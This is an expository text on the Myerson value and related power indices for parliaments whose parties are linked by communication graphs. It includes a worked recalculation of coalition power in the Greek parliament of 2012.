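Myerson bases fairness on what he calls the equal-gains principle, the everyday idea that two people should gain equally from cooperating with each other. He concedes that this involves comparing different people's utility, which the theory of individual decisions cannot justify, but he cites bargaining experiments as evidence that people do care about equal gains.

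The natural argument for giving two parties equal gains from a link is that the link needs the consent of both and either can break it. This makes them equals with regard to the link, but not in other respects. On the four-party line, B and C each lose 2/24 if the link between them is broken, which is all of B's power but only a seventh of C's. B might well accept less than an equal gain to avoid losing everything.

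The uniqueness proof does not depend on the gains being equal either. Myerson shows that for any fixed positive weights, exactly one rule makes the gains from each link inversely proportional to the weights of its two ends. If B always gained twice as much from a link as its partner did, it would have 5/6 on the three-party line, and A and C would have 1/12 each. The theorem shows what follows from equal gains, but the choice of equal gains needs a separate argument.

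Navarro and Perea offer such an argument in *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value*, using a bargaining procedure. Linked players negotiate in pairs over the difference between their final payoffs. Both name a price, and whoever names the higher one proposes a difference. If the other refuses, the proposer pays the price they named, the two lose their link, and bargaining starts again on the remaining graph. When players think ahead, every proposal is accepted, nobody pays a price, and the outcome is the Myerson value. Each pair agrees on the difference that would exist between them without their link. On the three-party line, for example, B would have 1/2 more than A without their link, and still has 1/2 more with it.

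However, the result does not cover parliaments. Navarro and Perea prove it only for graphs without cycles and for games in which a player always adds more to a coalition than to any smaller coalition within it. With three or more parties, a party's contribution would have to take at least three different values as the coalition grew, but in a voting game it can only be 0 or 1. The procedure shows how self-interested bargaining could produce equal gains, but not that it would in a parliament.

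Fairness also assumes that the only alternative to agreement is to lose the link. Navarro (2008), in *A Sensitive Flexible Network Approach*, notes that fairness amounts to equal bargaining power only under this assumption. Jackson objects that players can also form new links. In his example, player 2 can produce 1 with either player 1 or player 3, and no other graph produces anything. If only players 1 and 2 are linked, fairness gives them 1/2 each, even though player 2 could turn to player 3 and player 1 has nobody else. Jackson therefore considers the condition fundamentally flawed.

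How much this objection matters for voting power depends on what a link means. If a link represents an agreement that two parties have already made, the objection is strong. B may be governing with A while C waits to replace A, and a graph with only the link A–B leaves out this alternative. If a link means that two parties are able to cooperate, the graph should also include the link B–C. B is then in the middle of the line A–B–C and has a Myerson value of 2/3.

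Jackson also criticises the value of 2/3. In another of his examples, any single link is enough to produce a total value of 1, as in the three-party majority game. Any player could therefore take the middle position, and he finds equal payoffs more natural. His argument is convincing if A and C could form a link whenever they wanted, but not if they are left-wing and right-wing parties that refuse to govern as a pair, as in Feinberg's account of a missing link, because B is then the only party that can connect them.

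## Deciding which parties are linked

Seats and quotas are public, but nobody publishes a list of links, so anyone who calculates a Myerson value has to draw the graph first. A small change to the graph can change the values substantially. In the four-party example [51; 30, 15, 20, 35], party B has a value of 2/24 when the parties are linked in the line A–B–C–D. If B and C swap places on the line, C and D are no longer neighbours, every connected majority needs both B and C, and B's value rises to 10/24.

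### What a missing link means

Two parties without a link cannot form a majority together unless a party between them joins, even if they sometimes vote the same way. Whether this restriction is plausible depends on what the majority is for.

It is plausible that a left-wing and a right-wing party would not form a lasting government without a party between them, because they would have to agree on one budget after another while holding the most distant positions in the parliament. Benati and Vittucci Marzetti note that such coalitions are rare in Western parliaments.

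The assumption that only connected parties can act together is much less plausible for a single vote against something. Suppose that B governs alone in [51; 40, 20, 40] and proposes a bill that A finds too timid and C too bold. Both vote no, and the bill falls by 80 votes to 20 without any agreement between them. The restricted game allows for this, since B cannot pass anything alone. But A and C could also bring B down with a motion of no confidence, which needs 51 votes in favour but does not require them to agree on what comes next. That motion fails in the restricted game because A and C are not connected. The Shapley-Shubik index, which gives each party 1/3, describes votes of this kind better. The Myerson value on a left-right line is best read as power over forming a government or a lasting programme.

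### Neighbours on a left-right line

The simplest rule orders the parties from left to right and links each to its neighbours. Napel and colleagues place such graphs in the tradition of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who argued in *Conflict of Interest* (1970) that parties prefer winning coalitions whose members have similar goals. He expected minimal connected winning coalitions to form. *Evaluating Conflict of Interest Theory* (1984) defines these as coalitions that have no gap in the ideological order and stop winning if any member leaves. The minimal winning coalitions of the restricted game are almost the same, but they can also include a party that is needed only to close a gap.

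Axelrod tested his theory on 17 Italian cabinets, ten of which were of the kind it predicted. On average, only 2.6 of the 128 possible winning coalitions were of this kind at any one time, so chance alone would have produced 0.34 such cabinets. He concluded that these coalitions were 29 times more likely to form than the average winning coalition. *Evaluating Conflict of Interest Theory* objects that the figure of 128 assumes parties of equal size. But it holds for any eight parties as long as no split is exactly even, because either a coalition or its complement then has the majority. The benchmark is a weaker point, since it treats a government of all eight parties as just as likely as any other, and most theories would beat that.

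Axelrod also found that these cabinets lasted 14 months on average, compared with 8 months for the others. However, *Evaluating Conflict of Interest Theory*, which covered Western European cabinets from 1945 to 1980, found no country in which this type of coalition was significantly related to duration in the statistical sense.

The rule needs only an order of the parties. Its typical error is to get that order wrong, and as the swap of B and C shows, one mistake between two similar parties can change a value fivefold. Sometimes no correct order exists, because a regional party may side with the left on welfare and with the right on taxes. The rule also links neighbours however far apart they are, so even a party that nobody wants to work with has at least one link.

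### Positions and distances

If parties have numerical positions, one can link any two that are close enough. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* studies where parties would place themselves under this rule. It puts them on a scale from 0 to 1 and links any two whose positions differ by at most d. It keeps d below 1/2 because otherwise a party at the edge of the scale could deal directly with one at the median. Unlike the neighbour rule, the distance rule can leave an extreme party without links.

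The difficulty is choosing d. Suppose that the four parties stand at 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.75.

| d | Pairs with a link | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to just under 0.25 | AB, BC | 8/24 | 8/24 | 8/24 | 0 |
| 0.25 to just under 0.45 | AB, BC, CD (and AC from 0.40) | 2/24 | 2/24 | 14/24 | 6/24 |
| 0.45 to just under 0.50 | all except AD | 4/24 | 4/24 | 8/24 | 8/24 |

D, the largest party, has no power if d is 0.24 and a quarter of the total if d is 0.25. Party positions usually come from expert surveys or codings of manifestos, which are seldom accurate to the second decimal place. But the middle row covers a wide range of thresholds, so anyone who can defend a d between 0.25 and 0.45 does not need to pick an exact value.

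*The Cost of Principles* (See, Bachrach and Kohli, 2014) replaces the single threshold with an interval of positions that each party will accept. Two parties are compatible only if each one's position lies within the other's interval. When there are several issues, the two parties must accept each other on every one. Separate intervals are more realistic than a common d, because a small centrist party may be less choosy than a large one on the left or right, but they require an estimate of each party's tolerance as well as its position.

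Line-clique graphs use positions without any threshold. Benati and Vittucci Marzetti put all voters with the same position into one clique, a group whose members are all linked to one another, and arrange the cliques along a line. Each voter is linked only to the others at its own position and to those at the next occupied position on either side. Benati and Vittucci Marzetti show that the connected coalitions of such a graph are the feasible coalitions in a model that Pajala and Widgrén proposed in 2004 for the Council of the European Union. The data on positions come from a collection by Thomson and colleagues, which records where governments stood on individual proposals, such as one on auctioning carbon credits to airlines. Each proposal therefore has its own graph.

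This rule can handle parties with the same position, which the neighbour rule cannot. If B and C are tied, with A to their left and D to their right, neither order of B and C is right. The line-clique graph links every pair except A and D, which gives the values in the last row of the table. But the result depends on how finely positions are measured. If a more detailed scale puts B slightly to the left of C, the graph becomes the simple line, B's value is halved, and C's rises from 8/24 to 14/24. Line-clique graphs also ignore the size of the gaps between occupied positions, so they always connect the whole body, however divided it is.

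### Statements and voting records

Parties often announce whom they will and won't work with. Skibski, Suzuki and colleagues (2020) give an example from the Polish Senate in *Signed Graph Games*. The governing party, PiS, won 48 per cent of the seats, more than any other party, but could not get its candidate for speaker elected. During the campaign, all the major opposition parties had ruled out a coalition with PiS. A graph based on ideological distances might well have linked PiS to one of them.

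Parties' statements are direct evidence about cooperation and date from before the government forms, but they are incomplete and strategic. Parties have more reason to announce whom they reject than whom they would accept, so the modeller has to decide how to treat pairs that have said nothing about each other. Parties may also abandon a promise to voters after the election result. It can also be unclear what a refusal covers. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* recounts that other Swedish parties long kept the Sweden Democrats out of direct cooperation in government, even after the party had become important for parliamentary majorities. Omitting the links between them would be right for a study of who gets ministries but may be wrong for a study of who passes the budget.

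Links can also be estimated from voting records. Szwabiński and Gunia (2025), in *Network Analysis of Parliamentary Voting*, propose linking members of the Polish Sejm, the lower house, more strongly the more similarly they vote. Cardoso, Lima and colleagues treat such link strengths as approximate probabilities that two members agree. The data are plentiful and need no expert judgement, but parties in government vote together because they are in government. Links estimated from those votes largely reproduce the existing coalition, so a power index based on them cannot explain how that coalition formed. Using votes from an earlier parliament reduces this problem, although the government of the time still affected those votes.

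### When a mediator is not enough

Whichever of these rules produces the graph, the Myerson value assumes that parties can govern together if a chain of links connects them. If A can work with B and B with C, then all three can form a coalition, even if A and C refuse to work with each other. This assumption fails when parties maintain a cordon sanitaire, an agreement to keep a radical party out of government. In Germany, the refusal to cooperate with the AfD is known as the firewall.

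Suppose that A is the radical party in the four-party example. C and D have ruled out any government that includes A, but its neighbour B has not. On the line A–B–C–D, ABC still wins because a connection through B is enough for A and C to be in the same coalition, even though C has refused to govern with A.

Bergantiños, Carreras and García-Jurado (1993), in *Cooperation when some players are incompatible*, use a graph in the opposite way, linking players who cannot cooperate. Jané Ballarín (2023), in *The complexity of power indices in voting games with incompatible players*, applies this to voting by letting a coalition win if it contains a majority in which no two members are incompatible. In the example, the incompatible pairs are AC and AD, so ABC no longer wins and CD is the only minimal winning coalition left.

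| Party | Seats | Myerson value on the line | Shapley-Shubik index with A incompatible with C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2/24 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 2/24 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 14/24 | 12/24 |
| D | 35 | 6/24 | 12/24 |

The cordon doubles D's power, because C can no longer turn to A and B instead. It also reduces B's power to zero, although no party has refused to work with B.

Cutting the link between A and B would give the same figures, but this way of representing a cordon with the Myerson value does not work in general, because it also rules out a government of A and B. That is harmless here only because the two have 45 seats, which is short of a majority. If they had a majority, the cut would exclude a government that both would accept.

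The two models sometimes agree. In [51; 40, 20, 40], AB and BC are majorities without an incompatible pair, so B has 2/3 whether A and C merely lack a link or refuse each other. The models differ when a majority needs both hostile parties or a mediator. Jané Ballarín shows that if at least one minimal winning coalition of the original game has no incompatible pair, the minimal winning coalitions of the new game are exactly the original ones without such a pair. A null party therefore stays null, whereas in Myerson's model it can gain power as a bridge between other parties, as the middle party without votes does in [2; 1, 0, 1].

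See and colleagues also require every pair in a coalition to be compatible, but their index for the middle one of three equal parties is 1/2 instead of 2/3. The difference arises because their index, like the spectrum value, leaves out the orders in which the two incompatible parties come first, not because different governments are possible.

Pairwise compatibility does not distinguish two parties that need a mediator from two that no mediator can reconcile. Skibski and colleagues therefore use signed graphs. A positive link joins parties that can cooperate directly, a negative link joins parties that refuse to work together, and two parties without a link can cooperate through others. A coalition is feasible if positive links connect all its members, directly or through other members, and no negative link joins any two of them.

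Their version of the Myerson value stays close to the original conditions of fairness and component efficiency, but it is awkward as a power index. It divides a coalition into components using links of both signs and assigns zero to any component that contains a hostile pair. With negative links from A to C and D, CD wins but ACD loses. A's value is then −8/24, B's is 0, and C and D have 4/24 each, so the total is zero even though C and D can govern on their own.

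Skibski and colleagues consider letting a coalition split up to avoid its conflicts. They reject this for games in general, partly because there may be several ways to split. In a voting game with a quota above half, having several ways hardly matters, because at most one part can win, so the best split is worth 1 or 0. One can therefore use Jané Ballarín's approach and let a coalition win whenever it contains a feasible majority. In the example, this gives C and D 1/2 each, as in the table, and still lets B and D cooperate through C.

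### Uncertain and unequal links

Parties are often neither clearly willing nor clearly unwilling to cooperate. Calvo, Lasaga and van den Nouweland (1995), in *Probabilistic graphs in cooperative games*, give every pair of parties a probability that their link exists and assume that these probabilities are independent. The worth of a coalition is then the probability that the links among its members connect a majority. Because the Shapley-Shubik formula is a weighted sum of these worths, the result equals the average of the Myerson values on all possible graphs, each weighted by its probability. On the three-party line, if A and C also have a link with probability p, B's value is

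(1 − p) × 2/3 + p × 1/3 = (2 − p)/3,

and A and C have (1 + p)/6 each. B's advantage shrinks steadily as p rises, with no threshold at which it suddenly disappears.

Before the Spanish election of June 1993, Calvo and colleagues asked several political analysts to estimate how compatible each pair of parties was, and averaged the answers. The average was 0.64 for the Socialists (PSOE) and the Catalan party CiU, 0.23 for the Socialists and the conservative PP, and 0.81 for CiU and the Basque party PNV. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers merged four of the smallest parties into two pairs and gave another small party no links. A majority required 176 of the parliament's 350 seats.

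| Party | Seats | Shapley-Shubik index | Value with estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSOE | 159 | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| PP | 141 | 0.167 | 0.113 |
| IU (left) | 18 | 0.167 | 0.128 |
| CiU | 17 | 0.167 | 0.186 |
| PNV | 5 | 0 | 0.050 |
| CC (Canary Islands) | 4 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Others | 6 | 0 | 0.028 |

PNV's five seats never decide a majority, but the party can connect the Socialists and CiU, who together have exactly 176 seats. The Socialists went on to govern alone with the support of PNV and CiU. The values add up to 0.9945, which is the probability that the links connect some majority.

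Calvo and colleagues then raised the compatibility of PP and IU, the two main opposition parties, from 0.14 to 0.70. PSOE's value fell from 0.452 to 0.406, but the value of CiU, which supported the government, rose from 0.186 to 0.207. They conclude that one generally can't predict such effects without calculating them. In this case, though, CiU's rise can be explained from the seat numbers. Either PP or IU already has a majority with PSOE, so the link between PP and IU matters only for a majority without PSOE, which also needs CiU. CiU therefore gains exactly as much as PP and IU each do.

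Calvo Ramón and Lasaga (1997), in *Probabilistic Graphs and Power Indices*, present the method for the Spanish parliament and also study the stability of government coalitions. Skibski and Yokoo (2017), in *An Algorithm for the Myerson Value in Probabilistic Graphs*, apply it to the likelihood, before the 2015 general election, that pairs of British parties would collaborate.

Small errors in the estimates now cause only small errors in the values, which is an advantage over a yes-or-no graph. The assumption that links are independent is harder to defend. If the Socialists are open to one regional party, they are probably more open to the next, and later work has dropped the assumption for this reason among others. Calvo and colleagues also point out that pairwise probabilities cannot describe a party that would work with each of two others but not with both at once. An analyst who rates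 two parties at 0.45 may mean that they agree on a little less than half of all issues, which is not the same as a 45 per cent chance of full cooperation.

The result depends on what the link weights mean. González-Arangüena, Manuel and del Pozo (2015), in *Values of games with weighted graphs*, distinguish several kinds of weight, each with its own formula. In their example, players 1 and 3 want to cooperate, and the weights are 0.1 for their direct link, 0.4 for the link between 1 and 2, and 0.5 for the link between 2 and 3.

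- If weights measure trust, a path is as good as its weakest link, and the best path is the one through player 2. Players 1 and 3 achieve 0.4 of what they could with full trust.
- If weights are independent probabilities, the chance that at least one path exists is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.28.
- If weights are distances, a path counts as 1/(1 + its length). The direct link is now the best, and it gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

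A table of "closeness scores" is therefore not enough to calculate a value.

### Blocs agreed in advance

Some parties commit to acting together before negotiations begin, for instance by running on a joint list. A graph cannot represent this commitment, because a link allows two parties to cooperate but doesn't oblige them to. Guillermo Owen proposed a different index for such blocs in 1977. In this index, the blocs join a coalition in random order, and all the members of one bloc join, also in random order, before the next bloc begins.

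If B and C form a bloc in the four-party example and there is no graph, the three blocs have 30, 35 and 35 seats, and any two of them win. Each bloc gets 8/24, and B and C divide theirs into 2/24 and 6/24, the same amounts they had without the bloc. The agreement only shifts 2/24 from D to A, because D can no longer govern with C alone. The coalition AD, which the line rules out, remains possible. For parties with both fixed allies and limited contacts, Vázquez-Brage and colleagues combine the two restrictions by calculating Owen's index for the restricted game.

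### A checklist for defending a graph

1. Say what the majority is for. A graph for forming governments may be wrong for votes of no confidence.
2. Fix the rule, the data and any threshold before looking at who governed. *Evaluating Conflict of Interest Theory* warns that a theory becomes unfalsifiable if its own success serves to validate the party positions. The same is true of links that someone adjusts until the right government comes out.
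3. List the connected majorities and ask of each whether all its members would really govern together. If some pair would refuse even with a mediator, add incompatibilities.
4. List the majorities that the graph rules out, and look for past governments of that kind in the same country.
5. If links have weights, say whether they are probabilities, distances or something else, and where they come from.
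6. Recalculate the values with every link that a reasonable critic might add or remove, and publish the range.

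## A worked case: the Greek parliament of 2012

Greece held two parliamentary elections in 2012, on 6 May and 17 June, and the same seven parties won seats in both. Talks on forming a government failed after the first election and succeeded after the second. In *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, Constandina Koki and Stefanos Leonardos use the same graph for both parliaments, so any difference between the May and June values comes only from the change in seats. Their June values are correct, but their May values do not follow from the seats and links they use.

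### Seats and links

The parties disagreed mainly over the bailout agreements, under which Greece received international loans in return for austerity measures.

| Party | Position | Seats in May | Seats in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Democracy (ND) | centre-right, for the bailout | 108 | 129 |
| SYRIZA | radical left, against | 52 | 71 |
| PASOK | centre-left, for | 41 | 33 |
| Independent Greeks (ANEL) | right-wing, against | 33 | 20 |
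| Communist Party (KKE) | far left, against | 26 | 12 |
| Golden Dawn (GD) | neo-Nazi, against | 21 | 18 |
| Democratic Left (DIMAR) | moderate left, in between | 19 | 17 |

A majority requires 151 of the 300 seats. ND owed its large lead to a rule that gives the largest party 50 extra seats (OSCE/ODIHR, *Greece, Early Parliamentary Elections, 6 May 2012*, 2012). In May, ND won 18.85 per cent of the vote and SYRIZA 16.78 per cent, but ND received more than twice as many seats as SYRIZA.

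Koki and Leonardos based their six links on the parties' programmes and on their public statements about possible coalitions:

```
KKE ——— SYRIZA ——— DIMAR ——— PASOK
           |           \    /
         ANEL            ND          GD (no links)
```

A graph that instead linked neighbours from left to right would place ANEL between ND and Golden Dawn, so those three parties would have had a connected majority of 162 seats in May. It would also leave out the link between SYRIZA and ANEL, two parties that governed together in 2015.

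### June: ND and PASOK have a majority

Golden Dawn has no links, so it is null. Leaving it out does not affect the other values, which makes this a game with six parties. After the June election, the restricted game has three minimal winning coalitions:

- ND and PASOK, with 162 seats
- ND, DIMAR and SYRIZA, with 217 seats
- SYRIZA, DIMAR, PASOK, ANEL and KKE, with 153 seats

ND and SYRIZA have 200 seats between them, but only DIMAR can connect them without giving ND a majority before SYRIZA joins. The coalition without ND has only two seats to spare, so it needs all five of its parties.

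With six parties, a losing coalition has a weight of 2/60 if it has one or four members, 1/60 if it has two or three, and 10/60 if it has none or five. DIMAR, for example, is pivotal when ND and SYRIZA have already joined and PASOK has not. KKE and ANEL may each be present or absent, so there is one such coalition with two members, two with three members and one with four, for a total of 5/60. DIMAR is also pivotal when it joins SYRIZA, PASOK, ANEL and KKE, which adds 2/60. Its Myerson value is therefore 7/60.

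The second column of the table shows how many losing coalitions of one, two, three and four members each party turns into winning ones.

| Party | Coalitions by size (1, 2, 3, 4) | Myerson value | Published value | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ND | 1, 5, 8, 5 | 25/60 = 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| PASOK | 1, 4, 5, 3 | 17/60 = 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| SYRIZA | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 7/60 = 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
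| DIMAR | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 7/60 = 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| KKE | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2/60 = 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| ANEL | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2/60 = 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| GD | none | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

SYRIZA has more than twice as many seats as PASOK, but the two parties have the same Shapley-Shubik index because either can give ND a majority. On the graph, PASOK can do this directly, while SYRIZA also needs DIMAR.

### May: every majority needs DIMAR

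In May, ND and PASOK had 149 seats, two short of a majority. The minimal winning coalitions of the restricted game were:

- ND, PASOK and DIMAR, with 168 seats
- ND, DIMAR and SYRIZA, with 179 seats
- SYRIZA, DIMAR, PASOK, ANEL and KKE, with 171 seats

DIMAR belongs to all three, so it is a veto party. The coalition without ND does not need DIMAR's seats, because the other four parties have 152, but only DIMAR connects PASOK to SYRIZA, ANEL and KKE.

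This time the second column covers losing coalitions of two to five members, since no party can complete a majority with a single partner.

| Party | Coalitions by size (2, 3, 4, 5) | Myerson value | Published value | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIMAR | 2, 5, 5, 1 | 27/60 = 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| ND | 2, 5, 4, 0 | 15/60 = 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| SYRIZA | 1, 2, 2, 0 | 7/60 = 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
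| PASOK | 1, 2, 2, 0 | 7/60 = 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| KKE | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2/60 = 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| ANEL | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2/60 = 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| GD | none | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

DIMAR, the smallest party in the parliament, has almost twice ND's power. Its Shapley-Shubik index is the same as Golden Dawn's.

### Checking the published values

The published value of 0.22 for DIMAR cannot be right. DIMAR joins after both ND and PASOK in a third of all orders. In each of these, no majority can form before DIMAR arrives, and one forms as soon as it does, so DIMAR is pivotal. Its value must therefore be at least 1/3.

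ND cannot have more power than DIMAR either. Whenever ND completes a majority, DIMAR has already joined the coalition. If the two swap places in the order of joining, DIMAR becomes pivotal instead, so DIMAR is pivotal at least as often as ND.

The published May values probably come from wrongly counting three coalitions without DIMAR as winning, since this error reproduces them exactly. The three coalitions are ND, PASOK and SYRIZA together with KKE, ANEL or both. Neither ND nor PASOK is linked to SYRIZA, KKE or ANEL, so each coalition splits into ND–PASOK, with 149 seats, and a smaller group around SYRIZA. Counting the coalitions as connected lowers DIMAR's value from 27/60 to 13/60 and raises ND's from 15/60 to 19/60. The same mistake would not have changed the June values, because ND and PASOK then had a majority and these coalitions won anyway.

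The correction removes one of the paper's findings. Koki and Leonardos report that SYRIZA's Myerson value fell between the elections, although the party gained 19 seats, and they attribute the fall to the link between ND and PASOK. In fact, SYRIZA's Myerson value is 7/60 after both elections. Only its Shapley-Shubik index fell, from 0.16 to 0.12.

The correct values strengthen the paper's finding that DIMAR had considerable influence in May and lost its advantage in June. DIMAR's value falls from 27/60 to 7/60, instead of from 13/60 to 7/60. The whole change comes from the orders in which DIMAR joins after both ND and PASOK. DIMAR was pivotal in all of these orders in May, but in June whichever of ND and PASOK joins second is pivotal. DIMAR therefore loses 20/60, and ND and PASOK gain 10/60 each, which more than doubles PASOK's power even though it lost eight seats. No other party's value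 changes.

### How well the links fit the talks

The link between KKE and SYRIZA is the hardest to defend. On 8 May, KKE's leader Aleka Papariga turned down an invitation from SYRIZA's leader Alexis Tsipras to discuss a coalition. Blitz Quotidiano's *Grecia, il partito comunista rifiuta l'invito della sinistra radicale* reports that she refused because KKE wanted Greece to leave the European Union and the euro, whereas SYRIZA did not. LSE's *Understanding the Greek Communist Party* (2012) quotes Papariga as saying that the party had expected to lose votes by refusing, but that a lasting political mistake would have harmed it more. Its share of the vote then fell from 8.48 to 4.50 per cent.

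Koki and Leonardos know about the refusal but say the link should be understood at the level of voters, because polls indicated that almost half of KKE's May voters switched to SYRIZA in June. But the players in the game are parties with fixed numbers of seats, and the June figures already reflect the voters who switched, with KKE holding 14 fewer seats. The link adds the possibility that KKE's remaining members of parliament join a government with SYRIZA, which KKE had ruled out.

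Without this link, KKE would be a null player. So would ANEL, because the only minimal winning coalition it belonged to also included KKE. In May, DIMAR and ND would have 25/60 each, and SYRIZA and PASOK 5/60 each. In June, ND would have 35/60, PASOK 15/60, and SYRIZA and DIMAR 5/60 each.

SYRIZA also refused to govern with ND, even though the graph connects them through DIMAR. If we treat SYRIZA as incompatible with both ND and PASOK, the only minimal winning coalition left in May is ND, PASOK and DIMAR, and each gets 20/60. In June it is ND and PASOK, and each gets 30/60.

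Links from ANEL to ND and PASOK may also be missing. DW's *Last-ditch efforts in Greece to broker coalition* (2012) reports that ANEL was willing to support a deal with ND and PASOK if the government abandoned the terms of the bailout. Both parties had backed those terms, so leaving the links out is reasonable. But including the links would have given ND and PASOK another possible partner in May, and the three parties would have had 182 seats.

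| Assumption about the links | DIMAR in May | DIMAR in June |
|---|---|---|
| the six published links | 27/60 | 7/60 |
| no link between KKE and SYRIZA | 25/60 | 5/60 |
| SYRIZA incompatible with ND and PASOK | 20/60 | 0 |
| published links, plus ANEL–ND and ANEL–PASOK | 9/60 | 6/60 |

DIMAR's value falls by 20/60 in the first three rows because no majority could form without it in May, while ND and PASOK had a majority without it in June. The fall and the figure of 27/60 both depend on the judgement that ANEL's offer was not serious enough to count as a link, but the figure is less certain.

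Koki and Leonardos also calculate Owen's index for a bloc of ND, PASOK and DIMAR. The index requires no graph, but one has to know in advance which parties will form the bloc. DIMAR's share again falls, from 0.17 in May to 0.05 in June.

### DIMAR's choices

Journalists' assessment of DIMAR's position in May was similar to the one the Myerson value gives. DW's *Greek coalition talks fail* (2012) calls the party a potential king-maker. DIMAR could have given ND and PASOK a majority, but it chose not to.

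The day after the May election, DIMAR's leader Fotis Kouvelis ruled out a government with PASOK and ND, according to Reuters' *Greece's Democratic Left refuses to join bailout alliance*. He was willing to govern with other left-wing parties, but they had only 138 seats even with PASOK included. He later insisted that any coalition include SYRIZA, and the Mail & Guardian quotes him as saying that a government without it would not be "in harmony with the popular will". SYRIZA refused, and polls suggested it would do better in a new election.

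The graph cannot represent Kouvelis's condition. He rejected a coalition of ND, PASOK and DIMAR but would have accepted the same coalition with SYRIZA in it. A graph could allow the larger coalition and rule out the smaller one only if it linked SYRIZA to ND or PASOK, and SYRIZA wanted to govern with neither. The game also leaves out new elections. A party that expects to gain seats in one has a reason to refuse to join a majority coalition, however much power it has in the present parliament.

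In June, DIMAR joined ND and PASOK even though they no longer needed it, giving the coalition 179 seats. Fondation Robert Schuman's *General Elections in Greece* (2012) notes that DIMAR had already announced its readiness to join, while PASOK's leader Evangelos Venizelos wanted several left-wing parties in the government. ND's leader Antonis Samaras had hoped to include SYRIZA as well, according to RTTNews' *Samaras sworn in Greek Prime Minister*. The larger parties evidently wanted broader support for unpopular policies, a motive that a count of pivotal moves does not reflect. Kouvelis later gave a different reason for joining, recalling in To Vima's *Kouvelis* (2014) that Greece was facing expulsion from the eurozone and was close to collapse.

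The distribution of ministries does not match the values either. DW's *Uphill struggle* (2012) reports that neither PASOK nor DIMAR put any of its own politicians into the new cabinet. Measured by cabinet posts for party members, both parties received nothing, although PASOK had a Myerson value of 17/60. Commentators suspected that PASOK wanted to avoid responsibility for the government's policies, in which case its lack of posts is a poor measure of its bargaining power.

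The June 2012 values fit what happened when DIMAR left the government in June 2013. ND and PASOK stayed in office with 153 seats. With the seats from the May 2012 election, no connected majority could have survived without DIMAR.

The government fell after parliament failed to elect a president in December 2014. Electing one required 180 votes, and falling short meant an early general election. ND and PASOK's candidate received 168. SYRIZA, ANEL, what was left of DIMAR, KKE and Golden Dawn all voted no. They could do this without agreeing on a government, and Golden Dawn's votes counted as much as any other party's even though it had no links.

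Applying the same graph to the presidential vote would give implausible results. With the June seats and a quota of 180, ND, PASOK and DIMAR together are one vote short. The only minimal winning coalition is ND, DIMAR and SYRIZA, so each of these parties gets 1/3 and PASOK gets 0, even though it was one of the two parties proposing the candidate. Koki and Leonardos sensibly use indices without a graph for this vote. Their Shapley-Shubik figures are 0.63 for ND, 0.16 for SYRIZA and 0.08 for PASOK.

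## Choosing between the Myerson value and other indices

DIMAR's measured power depends on the choice of formula as well as on the seats and links. Its Myerson value in May 2012 was 27/60, but a rule that never gives a majority less than it could win alone would have given DIMAR everything, because every connected majority needed it. After the June election, no division of the prize would have met that condition. Other formulas count coalitions instead of orders, treat the links as the players, or allow only certain ways of building a majority.

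### Counting coalitions

In 1986, Guillermo Owen introduced the restricted Banzhaf index, which is the Banzhaf index of the restricted game. In the three-party example, [51; 40, 20, 40] on the line A–B–C, each party can join four coalitions of the other parties, including the empty one. B is pivotal when it joins A, C or AC, so its index is 3/4. A and C are each pivotal only when joining B alone, so each has an index of 1/4.

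These values add up to 5/4 because they are chances of being decisive, not shares of a prize. The difference matters most under high quotas. When seven connected parties must all agree, each has a Myerson value of 1/7 but a restricted Banzhaf index of only 1/64. Each can expect a seventh of the prize if they succeed, but a party is decisive only when the other six agree, which will rarely happen.

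The restricted Banzhaf index meets Myerson's fairness condition but not component efficiency. If B and C lose their link, for example, each loses 1/4. Scaling the values to add up to 1 makes them look like shares but breaks fairness, because B then loses 1/10 (from 3/5 to 1/2) while C loses 1/5 (from 1/5 to 0). The connected-coalition Banzhaf index is a variant that leaves out some of the pivotal moves that the restricted index counts.

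### Giving power to links

When all parties must agree, the restricted game is the same for every connected graph. The Myerson value, like any other index that uses only the restricted game, therefore gives the party at the centre of a star the same value as the others. Napel and colleagues consider this a loss of information about who connects whom.

The position value, which Peter Borm, Guillermo Owen and Stef Tijs proposed in 1992, keeps this information by treating the links as players. Links open one at a time in random order, and a set of links wins if it connects a majority. The two parties joined by a link each get half of its Shapley-Shubik index in this game. On the three-party line, either link is enough to connect a majority, so each has an index of 1/2. A and C each get 1/4 from their single link, and B gets 1/2 from its two.

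In a star of five parties under unanimity, all four links are necessary, so each has an index of 1/4. The central party gets 1/2 and the others get 1/8 each, compared with a Myerson value of 1/5 for every party. The central party's larger share is reasonable if each link is a separate agreement that it has to negotiate. It is less convincing if power means the ability to block a decision, because any of the five parties can do that.

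The position value can also give power to a party that no coalition needs to win. Take [2; 1, 1, 0] with links between all three parties. A and B can govern without C, which has no votes. But in a third of the orders in which the links can be added, A–C and B–C both come before A–B, so A and B are first connected through C. C therefore has a position value of 1/6, although its Shapley-Shubik index and Myerson value are both zero. Unlike the Myerson value, the position value does not always equal the Shapley-Shubik index when every pair of parties has a link.

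### The core and the median party

The core is the set of ways to divide the prize in which no coalition receives less than it could win on its own. In a voting game, every winning coalition must then receive the whole prize, so a party gets nothing if any winning coalition excludes it. Only veto parties, which belong to every winning coalition, can share the prize. If there is no veto party, the core is empty, as it was for the Greek parliament of June 2012.

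When the parties are arranged on a line, the restricted game always has a veto party. If you count seats from the left until you reach a majority, and then from the right, every connected majority contains the two parties where the counts stop and all parties between them. If the number of seats is odd and the quota is a bare majority, both counts stop at the party with the median seat, and the core assigns the whole payoff to that party.

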